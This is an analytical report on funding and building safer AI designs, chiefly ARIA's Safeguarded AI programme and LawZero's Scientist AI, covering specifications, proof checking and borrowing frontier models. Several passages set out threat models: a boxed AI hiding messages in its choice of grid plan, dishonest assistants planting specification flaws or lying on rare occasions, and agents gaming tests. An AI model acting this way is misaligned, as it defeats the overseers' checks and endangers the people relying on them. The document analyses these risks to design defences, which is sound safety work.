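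### Who already pays for this research

Frontier laboratories have strong reasons of their own to improve AI's mathematical ability. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all announced advances. Mathematical results bring good publicity and attract scientists as customers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that they could also help OpenAI persuade investors that it is close to general intelligence before it sells shares to the public.

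Start-ups are competing in the same field. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals have accepted papers based on proofs from Axiom Math, whose AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and then proves it. Harmonic built the Aristotle prover, and a timeline from the Lean project also lists Math, Inc., whose Gauss system formalised a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

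We can't easily tell how much the laboratories spend on mathematics, because the same model is also used to write software and answer emails. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each of the October results cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the training of the model. The zeta function result probably cost far more than the average. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to solve it. OpenAI denies the allegations.

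A safety funder who paid for another general-purpose prover would therefore be adding to work that several rich companies are already doing, and would change little for ordinary agents or the verifier. This assumes that outsiders will be able to use what the laboratories build, but OpenAI says only that it is working to release the model behind its October results.

### What the laboratories may leave undone

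The laboratories' interest in mathematics covers some kinds of proof that a verifier needs better than others. Competitions and famous open problems mostly concern exact statements about fixed mathematical objects, whereas a proof about a power grid has to account for many machines acting at once, some of which fail at random.

Suppose two pumps share the water tank, and each adds up to 2 litres if it reads a level below 90. Either pump is safe by itself, but if both read 89 before either acts, together they can take the tank to 93 litres, above its limit of 92. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing because they depend on the exact order of events. A proof has to cover every order in which the programs' steps can interleave, and there are 184,756 of these for two programs with ten steps each and about 5.6 trillion for three.

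Models have fewer proofs about concurrent and distributed systems to learn from. Cao and colleagues collected 2,126 verified proofs in Coq from the repositories they searched, but only 256 in TLA+, a language for modelling such systems. Their collection wasn't designed to measure which kinds of proof are neglected, and some proofs about concurrent programs are written in other languages. Still, a model trained on publicly available proofs would train on many more of some kinds than of others.

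Probabilistic claims need different techniques. An engineer may want to prove that a tank with an unreliable valve has at most a 0.1% chance of ever overflowing. One method gives every possible state a non-negative risk score, with 1 for an overflowing tank and 0.001 for the starting state. The engineer then proves that, whatever state the tank is in, its expected score after the next step is no higher than its present score. The chance of ever overflowing is therefore at most 0.001, because a larger chance would push the expected score above its starting value. Finding a suitable score is the hard part, much as finding an invariant is for an ordinary program.

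Funding these areas could produce a verifier sooner than funding another olympiad prover would, because fewer people seem to be working on them. Some of the research would also strengthen ordinary agents. An agent that could prove its own code free of concurrency errors would be a better programmer. Companies that run large computer systems lose money when concurrent programs fail, so some might eventually pay for the research themselves. Proven bounds on probabilities would help ordinary agents less. An agent that manages the tank needs a good estimate of the risk, which it can usually get by running a simulation.

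The gap may also close without a safety funder's help. If general models keep improving, one might find the risk score for a new controller as easily as current models find arguments in number theory. But someone would first have to write down, in a language that a proof assistant can check, how the valve fails and what the controller is supposed to prevent.

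## Specifications, modelling languages and proof tools

Before anyone can prove that a machine is safe, somebody has to write down what it must not do. Dalrymple and colleagues sort safety specifications into eight levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples here are for a warehouse robot that works near people:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
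| 0 | None | The robot copies recordings of careful drivers |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system | Inspectors watch the robot and give a verdict |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model decides whether a movement obeys "don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | The robot never touches a person while it is moving |
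| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | The same rule, but a network decides what counts as a person |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Engineers check separate AI-written rules for people, ladders and loads |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A full definition of physical harm, including blocked exits |
| 7 | A complete description of everything people might want in any context | Nobody knows how to write one |

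Levels 3 and 6 need no AI, though level 6 would take a lot of skilled labour. Levels 2 and 4 rely on language models and image recognition, both of which companies develop anyway. Level 5 needs AI that writes formal language well, and people who can tell when it has written the wrong thing.

### Collisions and harmful advice

Avoiding collisions is fairly easy to specify because it depends on positions and speeds, which the robot's world model already contains. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It covers 0.4 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers another 1.92 metres in those 1.2 seconds. The verifier therefore has to show that the robot always starts to react while the person is more than 3.32 metres away. Engineers would have to deal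 separately with a running person, who would break an assumption of the world model, and with a falling pallet, which isn't a collision with the robot.

It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. Whether a painkiller is harmful depends on the user's kidneys, their other medicines and what they would have done otherwise, so a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. "Harmful" is also vague enough that people disagree about whether encouraging someone to leave a secure job harms them, and a better theorem prover won't settle that disagreement.

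Designers often get around such problems by measuring something easier. Suppose they count how many of a health chatbot's 10,000 users go to hospital within a week. This count is a reasonable measure of an ordinary chatbot's advice, because bad advice makes people ill. But suppose better advice would prevent 5 admissions, while telling everyone with chest pain to stay at home would prevent 40. A system that searches for the advice that leads to the fewest admissions will tell people with chest pain to stay at home, and a verifier that uses the same count will certify the plan. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

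Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. If the limit is 100 admissions, the chatbot gains nothing by reducing them from 99 to 60. But the system will still pick the most effective plan for its task among those that pass. If the specification covers only collisions, and the warehouse robot can deliver more boxes by parking in front of a fire exit, a good enough planner will find that plan.

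Researchers could try to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data can fit several explanations. For example, a patient who refuses a drug may dislike the side effects or the price. Researchers could also make the rule stricter than necessary, such as by allowing the chatbot only to repeat approved leaflets. Compliance would then be easier to verify, but the chatbot would be much less useful.

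More capable AI should help with part of this work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two of them give different results. For example, one rule might forbid a robot from touching a person while moving, and another might forbid it from coming within half a metre of anyone. An AI system could point out that only the first rule lets the robot hand someone a box, and a person would then have to choose between the rules.

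The paper's examples show how much the difficulty varies. For software that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that the Rust version does the same thing as the original and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. For a medical agent, the specification is little more than a stated goal of accurate diagnoses and effective treatment, with no formal definition of either.

### A common language for models

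Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is building tools for writing and checking such specifications. Version 2 of the programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), divides the work into tooling and applications. The tooling covers mathematical theory, software infrastructure, how people and AI work together, and how institutions use the results. It also received the £18 million that ARIA had set aside for the cancelled machine-learning effort. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

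The theory teams want a common mathematical language because real machines mix several kinds of behaviour. In a water tank, the pump is either on or off, the level changes continuously and the valve may stick at random. Engineers already have languages for each of these, but can't easily combine them. Ammann wants a foundation on which experts can build their own modelling languages and connect them. It should work for infinite or continuous state spaces, as long as they are σ-compact. This roughly means that a countable series of bounded pieces covers every state, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the number line.

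The language must also express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose engineers know only that the valve sticks with a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it sticks at least once in 1,000 steps is between 9.5% and 63%. A verifier given only the lower figure could approve a dangerous plan.

Proofs about separate components also need rules for combining the proofs. Suppose one team proves that the pump draws at most 10 amps if the voltage is steady, and another proves that the voltage is steady if the pump draws at most 10 amps. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so together they establish neither conclusion. The proofs can be combined if both components start by behaving well and each one's good behaviour at one moment guarantees the other's at the next. Ammann is betting on category theory, a branch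 of mathematics that studies how things compose, to supply such rules for many kinds of model at once.

Many mathematicians are working on this part of the programme, but they have not yet finished the language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, which are meant to produce a single definition as long as a dissertation. The mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that 50 category theorists and software engineers working on the programme met in Bristol in August 2025. In May 2026 Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver.

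Designing the language takes very little AI, but using it at the intended scale takes a lot. Ammann compares her ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use, except that the heaviest users would be AI agents. Those agents will have been trained on enormous amounts of Python and almost nothing in the new language. Frontier laboratories have little reason to supply the missing training data, since their agents can already write a simulation in Python when no proof is required.

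### A store that checks proofs

Ordinary version-control software, which programmers use to combine their changes, compares lines of text, so it can combine two changes that are safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose a tank must never hold more than 92 litres, and its pump adds at most 2 litres at a time and stops once the tank holds 88. One agent installs a stronger pump that adds up to 4 litres at a time, which is safe because 88 + 4 = 92. Meanwhile, another agent raises the cut-off to 90, which is safe with the old pump because 90 + 2 = 92. The changes affect different lines, so the software combines them, and the tank can now reach almost 94 litres.

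Ammann proposes a store that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. Many agents could work on their own copies at the same time and combine the results later. If the combined version broke a limit, the store would reject it and identify the limit. It would recheck only what a change affects. If a library held 100,000 theorems that each took a tenth of a second to check, checking them all would take almost three hours, but checking the 50 affected by a change would take five seconds.

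Databases, version control and proof assistants are mature technologies, but nobody has yet combined them in this way for AI agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £14.2 million for the store and its user interfaces. Teams had to plan for several kinds of proof, including Lean proofs, and ARIA would decide after a year which teams should continue.

The store only checks and organises proofs, so it depends on agents that can find them quickly. Like any proof checker, it can't detect a mistaken specification.

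### Certificates that computers learn

An ordinary proof may be too hard to find for a power grid controlled by a neural network. Engineers can sometimes use a certificate instead, which is a mathematical object that guarantees the desired property if it passes a few checks. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a positive number to every state except the target. If that number always shrinks by at least a fixed proportion, the system must approach the target.

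Suppose a grid has a frequency error x and a generator error y. Each second, x changes to 0.5x + y and y changes to 0.5y. An obvious candidate for the function is x² + y², but it fails because it can rise. If x is 0 and y is 1, they change to 1 and 0.5, and the function rises from 1 to 1.25. The search can use this counterexample to find a better candidate, such as x² + 4y², which falls from 4 to 2 in the same case. A few lines of algebra show that this second function falls whenever either error is nonzero, so both errors shrink towards zero.

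For a more complicated system, software can train a neural network to act as the function. A verifier searches for states where the function does not decrease, the network trains on those states, and the process repeats until the verifier can prove that none are left. The previous section's risk score for an unreliable valve is a similar certificate for random events.

Ammann says that such certificates take far less work to check than to find. Checking can still take a lot of computation when the certificate is a neural network, because the verifier has to cover every state. If it divided each variable's range into 100 parts, two variables would give 10,000 boxes to check and six would give a trillion. Better methods can rule out many boxes at once, but a national grid has thousands of variables.

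Researchers have published such methods since at least 2021, and ARIA funds several of the people who developed them. Two other researchers it funds, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for separate components, which could avoid the need to check a large system all at once. The work mainly requires training small, specialised networks, so it depends less on frontier models than the rest of the toolkit does. A company could use a certificate to show that its controller is stable, but the certificate wouldn't make a general agent better at planning.

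### Interfaces for checking specifications

As AI does more of the proving, people's mistakes in the specification become a larger share of what can go wrong. Ammann therefore wants interfaces that expose hidden assumptions and unusual cases. An engineer auditing the warehouse robot might see a simulation in which it obeys every rule but leaves a worker trapped behind a row of boxes, and then add a rule about exits. The interfaces should also warn people while the robot is working if its sensor readings contradict the world model.

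Engineers already have editors for proof assistants and some tools for drawing models, including the Topos Institute's CatColab. It is less clear how to measure whether a new interface improves audits. In 2025 ARIA planned to rely on reviews from other teams in the programme, which would show whether people liked the interface. A stronger test would be to plant mistakes in specifications and count how many people find them.

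These interfaces need AI that understands both formal rules and what people probably meant by them. This creates a problem the store doesn't have, because a small program can catch a false proof but can't detect that an AI assistant has left the most worrying case out of its summary. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people here still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

Even with a perfect interface, people would still have to agree on what they want. A hospital and a household may accept very different levels of blackout risk, and the programme funds social scientists to study how to make such choices fairly. It also aims for certificates that a regulator can check without seeing a company's secrets, including evidence that the proof applies to the machine the company actually sells.

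### Why better checking could mean more agents

Of these tools, only the proof checker is likely to do much for a model's raw ability. Ammann wants it to run in parallel, close to the language model, so that agents get answers quickly. A laboratory training a theorem prover by reinforcement learning wants the same thing, because it has to check huge numbers of attempts. ARIA made this connection in its 2025 call, where it planned to judge the store partly by how well it worked with machine-learning training loops. The tools will also have permissive open-source licences, so a laboratory could use them as soon as they come out.

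The larger spillover may come from demand, because when checking is the main expense, improving the checker can do more to spread agents than improving the agent. Suppose an agent can write a control program for £20, but an engineer has to spend nine hours reviewing it at £100 an hour. The total is £920, and an agent that cost half as much would reduce it only to £910. If a proof cost £50 in computing and left the engineer with one hour of work on the specification, the total would fall to £170.

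Ammann presents much of this as a benefit. She wants AI to work in areas where a person now has to supervise every step, and she worries that people reject useful applications because they don't trust them. She also wants a small human team to be able to direct a much larger fleet of agents. HASH, a company the programme funds, describes a similar hope in *Safeguarded AI*. It expects proofs of safety to open safety-critical fields to language models. HASH sells modelling software, so this is a supplier's hope and doesn't show what customers will buy.

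More customers would also bring more revenue to the laboratories that train ordinary agents, and some of it would probably pay for stronger agents. In the earlier invented example, a modelling language arrived 36 months early and ordinary agents could use a tenth of that time. If extra demand raised their share to three-tenths, they would arrive 10.8 months sooner instead of 3.6, and the safer design's gain relative to them would fall from 14.4 months to 7.2. The project would still help the safer design more than ordinary agents, but it would do harm overall if each month by which ordinary agents arrived sooner were more than two-thirds as bad as a month of relative gain is good.

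The effect should vary a lot between industries. Better verification would reduce bugs at companies that already accept code from agents without much review, but it wouldn't give them many new uses for agents. Demand for agents would grow more in medicine or energy, where customers and regulators insist on careful checking. Agents there would at least work under a specification, although their developers could spend the revenue on agents that don't.

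### Verified software in use

The tools could also make computers much harder to break into, which weighs against this spillover. Ammann argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, and that defenders then need time to install each repair. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone looks for them. This would help against both human criminals and AI agents that try to escape the systems meant to contain them.

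The best evidence that this can work comes from HACMS, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight-control software for vehicles including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. But verification was slow. The seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, and at that rate a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

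AI has already reduced the labour for at least one widely used program. In 2026 a team at the Lean FRO, an organisation that develops Lean, used a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. However, that theorem covers only files that the library has compressed. An attacker would send a specially crafted file, and engineers would need further theorems to show that such a file can't, for example, use up all the computer's memory.

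ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals in cybersecurity, offers £20 million to test whether AI can make verification practical for software like this. It seeks three to six teams that will build and verify a component in six weeks. A separate team then has one week to attack it, and the cycle repeats after a week of review. One possible target is the software that runs AI models, where better security could stop thieves from copying the weights of either a Scientist AI Predictor or an ordinary agent.

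ARIA estimates that robust defences would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It bases this figure on a rough projection of the total cost of cyberattacks, of which it attributes 30–40% to attacks on code alone. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which a proof about code would not prevent. Verification tools can also help attackers somewhat. When a proof fails, the tool may return an input that makes the program misbehave, and an attacker could run the tool on somebody else's published code.

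The programme's results are still early. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a project in which HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of models and identified promising uses. HASH is now working with companies to build and test products, but ARIA does not report a verified system in operation. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026. The page lists the first call as archived and invites new applications on a rolling basis, but it does not yet name the successful teams. Once the attacks begin, faster proving will not be enough to stop them if the attackers mostly exploit things that the specification left out.

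## Borrowing capability from frontier models

Developers of a safer design may not have to do frontier research. Leading laboratories keep training models that are better at writing code, proving theorems and answering questions about the world, and they sell access to many of them. A small team could wait for those models, adapt them, and spend its money on the parts that nobody else is building. This approach would do little to strengthen ordinary agents.

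Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to spend £18 million on machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme, but concluded that frontier laboratories would probably supply much of what it wanted anyway.

### What ARIA planned to buy

ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals set out to challenge the claim that, even if people could specify safety in the real world, training an AI system whose solutions provably met the specification would not be economically competitive. ARIA offered £1 million in total to up to five small teams, which would spend three and a half months planning a research organisation. A single non-profit would then receive the £18 million and work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA's June 2025 call also required at least £3.6 million in commitments from other funders. For-profit companies couldn't receive the award, but a leading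 AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board. The winner had to meet demanding conditions on governance and security.

ARIA never expected the winner to pretrain a frontier model. The plan was to copy an existing one and train it further in several ways, to obtain four capabilities:

| Capability | What it would do for a power grid |
|---|---|
| World modelling | Turn engineers' knowledge into a mathematical model that people can audit and that predicts the effects of a change to the controls |
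| Coherent reasoning | Draw correct conclusions from that model quickly, such as the chance that two lines fail together |
| Safety verification | Prove that a plan is safe, or estimate a limit on the risk and reject plans above a threshold |
| Policy training | Train a controller that works well and is safe for a stated period, with a more cautious backup for when verification fails |

The resulting controllers were supposed to perform better and fail less often than uncertified alternatives, such as a language model running in a loop. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job and forecast how the results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA was therefore asking them to estimate how much their own work would add. It warned that it might not fund any of the applicants.

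### Why ARIA stopped

David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time and lead author of the guaranteed-safe framework, explained the cancellation in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Close to the application deadline, he told Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed that they should. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to develop proposals.

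Dalrymple's reason was that a dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable, because he expected "many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations for the last four or five.

METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but even with GPT-5's figure cut by that much, the task length would have nearly tripled in six months. Ammann also cites an index from the research organisation Epoch AI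 that combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

This is good evidence of fast general progress, but it supports some of the four forecasts better than others. METR's figures describe tasks that a model completes only half the time. That success rate is good enough for a prover, because the proof checker rejects failed attempts, and at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. It is much less useful for writing a world model, because no program can identify the wrong outputs for the engineers.

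A general-purpose AI has since produced a verified rewrite of zlib, which supports Dalrymple's forecast for verification. Better programming should also help models write simulations. But laboratories have less reason to make a model's probabilities agree with one another, which is part of what ARIA meant by coherent reasoning and what LawZero wants from the Predictor. Coherent reasoning may therefore not arrive by default, though Dalrymple expected "many" of the capabilities to do so.

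ARIA's timetable suggests another argument for cancelling, which Dalrymple didn't make in the interview. The theory teams were due to hand over the full modelling language in September 2026, and the engineers were due to finish its software in August or September 2027. The machine-learning team would have had the finished tools for only about four months before the programme ended.

A model copied in January 2026 would also have quickly fallen behind newer ones. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the best models at the end of 2027 would handle tasks nearly 300 times as long as those at the start of 2026. Even at one doubling every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, they would handle tasks about 11 times as long. The team's data and methods would have kept some of their value, because it could have repeated its training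 on newer models, but it would have had to keep replacing the model.

ARIA's argument is about value for money. An award that brought these capabilities forward by only a few months would have done little for either the safer design or ordinary agents.

### Less hope for gatekeepers

Ammann's second reason for changing the programme is that she now thinks timely international agreement on how to use powerful AI is less likely. The programme originally aimed to show that guaranteed-safe systems work, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through "gatekeepers", which check an AI system's proposals before anyone acts on them. It now concentrates on making society more resilient. This change of view explains the new goal, but she attributes the decision to move the £18 million to the pace of AI progress.

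ARIA's programme page gives a related reason for changing the applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to customers than general-purpose chat access. That plan relied partly on the hypothesis, which ARIA now considers false, that companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI (useful for both good and harm) openly available. A gatekeeper can still make a grid controller safer, but it does much less to contain a dangerous ability if people can get it elsewhere.

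ARIA moved the money to the programme's mathematical toolkit. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks, though existing projects could finish and a few might be extended. Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In early December 2026, ARIA's page still listed the machine-learning area as cancelled. ARIA now pays people to use capable models rather than develop one, and it has invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to find proofs that would otherwise be impractical.

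However, the programme may still help laboratories develop more capable models. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies are eager for difficult new training tasks, and that they could use the open-source toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning. Proof checking is harder to cheat than ordinary testing. A coding agent rewarded for passing 20 tests can write a program that recognises those 20 inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every input. Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", because models that have practised with the tools will make the tools more valuable. A laboratory could use the same exercises to train an ordinary agent, so the programme could still make such agents more capable even though its machine-learning award was cancelled.

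### Using a prover that nobody trusts

Guaranteed-safe AI is well suited to borrowing capability because a valid proof is equally good whichever model finds it. Suppose a grid operator rents three models from different companies, and each can prove the safety of half of all safe plans. If their failures were independent, at least one model would find a proof for 87.5% of the safe plans. The real figure would be lower because some plans are hard for every model, but adding a model could never make the proof checker accept a false proof. The operator could also change suppliers whenever a better model came out.

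ARIA's call proposed using a highly advanced AI that would be unsafe to release, keeping it in a secure box, and letting out only solutions with proof certificates. Other AI systems, at or below human level, would help experts write the world model and the specification.

The certificates were meant to show that a solution was unique as well as correct, likely because an untrusted system that can choose among correct solutions can use its choice to communicate. An AI choosing among 1,000 acceptable grid plans could encode any two letters in its choice, since there are only 676 possible pairs. With one plan a minute, it could send 2,880 letters a day to an accomplice who watches the grid. If the operator demands the cheapest acceptable plan, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the AI has nothing left to choose. But proving that no cheaper plan exists can be much harder than proving that one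 plan is safe.

A proof checker doesn't protect against a bad specification, so the models that help write the specification must be more trustworthy than the prover. Suppose an honest assistant makes 20 mistakes in the grid's specification, one of which could allow a blackout, and engineers catch 90% of all mistakes. On average, 0.1 dangerous mistakes will remain. If a dishonest assistant instead makes a single dangerous mistake, chosen so that engineers would catch it only half the time, 0.5 will remain on average, five times as many. An untrusted prover can then increase the risk by searching for plans that exploit a remaining mistake.

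Developers of guaranteed-safe AI can therefore use proofs from almost any source, but they have to be more careful about which models help with the world model and the specification. ARIA's plan to use weaker models for that work makes sense, though weaker models will also be less help with a system as complicated as a national grid.

### Why Scientist AI can borrow less

No small program can check whether a model reports its probabilities honestly. If a model gives tonight's plan a 2% chance of causing a blackout, one evening without a blackout is almost no evidence that the estimate is right. The operator would need roughly 200 evenings to distinguish a true risk of 2% from one of 5%, and a deceptive model could give accurate estimates on all of them, then lie on an unusual night. Bengio and colleagues therefore base much of their safety argument on how developers train the Predictor. Anyone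 who starts from an existing model also inherits the effects of training that broke their rules for the Predictor.

This is why the full design does not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor should learn what factual statements mean from a large contextualised dataset, and should be uncertain where that dataset provides too little information. An ordinary language model has already learned its meanings from text that does not separate facts from claims.

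LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a model trained on text that mentions undesirable behaviour is more likely to reproduce that behaviour.

Their theorem seems to imply a further reason, though this is an inference. Its limit is C × R, where R is the share of dangerous Predictors before training and C is how much training can multiply it. If a developer starts from a language model, R has to describe variations on that model instead of random starting weights. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of those variations inherited a drive that made them underestimate harm. If C were 1,000, as in the earlier example, the limit would rise from one in a million to 100%, so it would no longer rule anything out.

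The developer could count the earlier pretraining as part of the training process and keep the original R, but C would then have to cover everything that happened during pretraining. Pretraining on text imitation breaks the rule that the Predictor must train only on contextualised data. If the borrowed model is a chat assistant or an agent, its training also broke the rule against rewarding consequences, and that rule is the main reason to expect C to be small. A model that has only been pretrained therefore looks like a safer starting point than a finished assistant, though neither was trained the way the argument requires.

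In principle, enough further training would remove these problems, because a Predictor that reached the posterior would be the same wherever it started. But developers borrow a model to avoid most of the training, and nobody knows how much further training it would take to erase what the model had learned.

LawZero can still use published improvements in how to train large networks to build Scientist AI, and the scaffold can take proposals from an untrusted agent. The dataset can also include proven statements as facts, so a theorem from an OpenAI model could be added once Lean had checked the proof and someone had checked its formal statement.

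An existing language model could probably serve as the Explainer too, since Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation and "not an independent source of truth". This carries some risk, because if a dishonest Explainer never suggested that a relay might be faulty, the Predictor's average could leave out the most important danger. The Explainer also influences which hidden facts the Predictor learns about during training.

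Existing models are also an obvious choice for rewriting raw text into labelled records, but their mistakes would go into the training data. The safety argument assumes that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result. A dishonest model could violate that assumption by recording a few false claims as measurements. Recording nearly everything as somebody's claim would limit the damage, because people could then more thoroughly check the few records marked as facts.

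### LawZero's money and plans

When LawZero launched in June 2025, Bengio intended to start with open-source models, according to TRT World. He wanted to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to pay for training on the scale of the leading models. But if LawZero's first products start from open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download), the safety theorem will probably not cover them.

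LawZero's launch funding could pay for a demonstration but not for a frontier model. It had about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last around 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is about $1.7 million a month for a staff of 15 and all their computing. Be Giant, a Canadian publication, later gave the launch funding as $40 million without naming the currency. This is probably the same money in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time.

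LawZero (2025) also announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August. Canada has promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which together would increase LawZero's resources several times over. NVIDIA has donated computing power.

Even with this support, LawZero is small compared with the companies it would have to match. AMD paid $8.2 billion for the world-model company World Labs, more than 270 times LawZero's launch funding. That price bought a whole company rather than a training run, but it shows how much money is available for world modeling, one of the capabilities that safer designs need. ARIA's £18 million was less than LawZero had at launch.

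The gap matters because Bengio wants the guardrail to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, as he put it in remarks quoted by TRT World. That standard seems about right for an agent that may be trying to deceive its guardrail. It may be stricter than necessary for some other jobs, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one.

A guardrail built on open weights will lag the best agents by as much as those weights do, plus the time LawZero needs to adapt them. In competition mathematics, the lag between open weights and the best systems seems to be about a year or less. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad, and the small open-weight model that used the Magenta software solved all six problems from the 2026 one. Mathematics probably overstates how good open models are, though, because Lean can be used to check their proofs for mistakes, and a guardrail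 watching an agent negotiate a contract has no equivalent checker.

How much a delay matters also depends on how fast agents are improving. If METR's time horizon doubles every 89 days, the best agents can handle tasks about four times as long as a model six months behind can, and about 17 times as long as a model a year behind can. If it doubles every seven months, those ratios fall to about 1.8 and 3.3. This suggests that borrowing old models becomes riskier when progress speeds up, though the ratios don't measure how many dangerous actions a guardrail would miss, because judging an action is different from completing a long task.

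### The cost of waiting

If a team waits for frontier laboratories to develop a capability, its own research doesn't speed up ordinary agents, but the capability arrives together with the agents the team wanted to make safe. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that can run a power grid without supervision and prove that its plans are safe. A grid company could connect the model to its controls within weeks, before anybody has built a verifier around it.

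The delay depends on what the safety team did while waiting. If the modelling language, the model of the grid and the specification are ready, adapting the new prover might take three months. If work on them starts only when the AI model comes out and takes three years, ordinary agents could be running grids throughout that time. ARIA's decision makes most sense as an attempt to finish these parts before the capability arrives.

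Borrowers also depend on what laboratories choose to release. OpenAI had a model that could settle open research problems before outsiders could use it. A laboratory could use such a model internally as an agent months before an outside safety team could use it as a prover.

Waiting helps Scientist AI less than it helps guaranteed-safe AI, which can use each new model as a prover almost immediately. LawZero can't turn a new agent into a Predictor without weakening its safety argument. It can benefit from cheaper computing and better training methods, but its guardrail has to meet a higher standard each time agents improve. If Bengio is right about that standard, LawZero will eventually have to pay for a training run on the scale of the leading laboratories, even if it waits.

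Both designs also become more dependent on frontier models just as those models may be getting harder to trust. A model able to write the specification for a national grid may also be able to hide a dangerous gap in it. Ammann's plan doesn't require anyone to trust AI blindly, but she lists among the programme's open questions whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

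## Keeping capability advances from spreading

A team that can't borrow a capability has to develop it, and may then want to keep the result from strengthening ordinary agents. The team could limit what its system learns, limit who sees the results, or postpone the research that other developers would find most useful. Each of these options makes the safer design harder to build or sell.

### A prover that reads only mathematics

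Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a theorem prover only on mathematics and computer science. Its only action would be to add checked facts to a formal library, and it would never learn to talk to people about other subjects. They propose these limits to keep the prover from seeking power, but the limits would also make a stolen copy less useful for tasks such as negotiating contracts, because it would never have read a contract.

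The computer science literature, though, explains how to break into computers, how to train AI models and how researchers test whether a model is misbehaving. A prover trained on all of it would have little information about hospitals but a lot about the machines it runs on. Its developers could leave those topics out of the training data, but it would then probably be worse at verifying security software, one of the most promising uses for a prover.

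The prover would also receive information about the outside world whenever people used it. Checking a plan for a power grid, for example, requires a formal model of the grid. The operator could rename every quantity, so that the prover is given "x₁₇ ≤ 250" instead of a limit on a hospital's supply line. The proof would be just as valid, but a language model could no longer use the names as hints about which facts matter.

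It is unclear whether such a narrow prover could keep up with general models. Proofs about a grid controller don't require knowledge of contracts, and specialised provers improved quickly in 2025. But the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 results was general, and a narrow prover would have far less text to learn from. Researchers could test this directly by training a model from scratch on mathematics and computer science, then comparing it with a general model that had the same computing budget.

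The narrow prover may not have to match the general one, but any gap costs money. Suppose the general prover approves 95% of a grid's plans in time and the narrow one approves 80%. The operator would then use the cautious backup controller 20% of the time instead of 5%. If the backup costs an extra £1,000 an hour, using the narrow prover costs about £1.3 million a year. The proof checker accepts valid proofs from either system, so the operator has little reason to pay this unless a regulator requires it.

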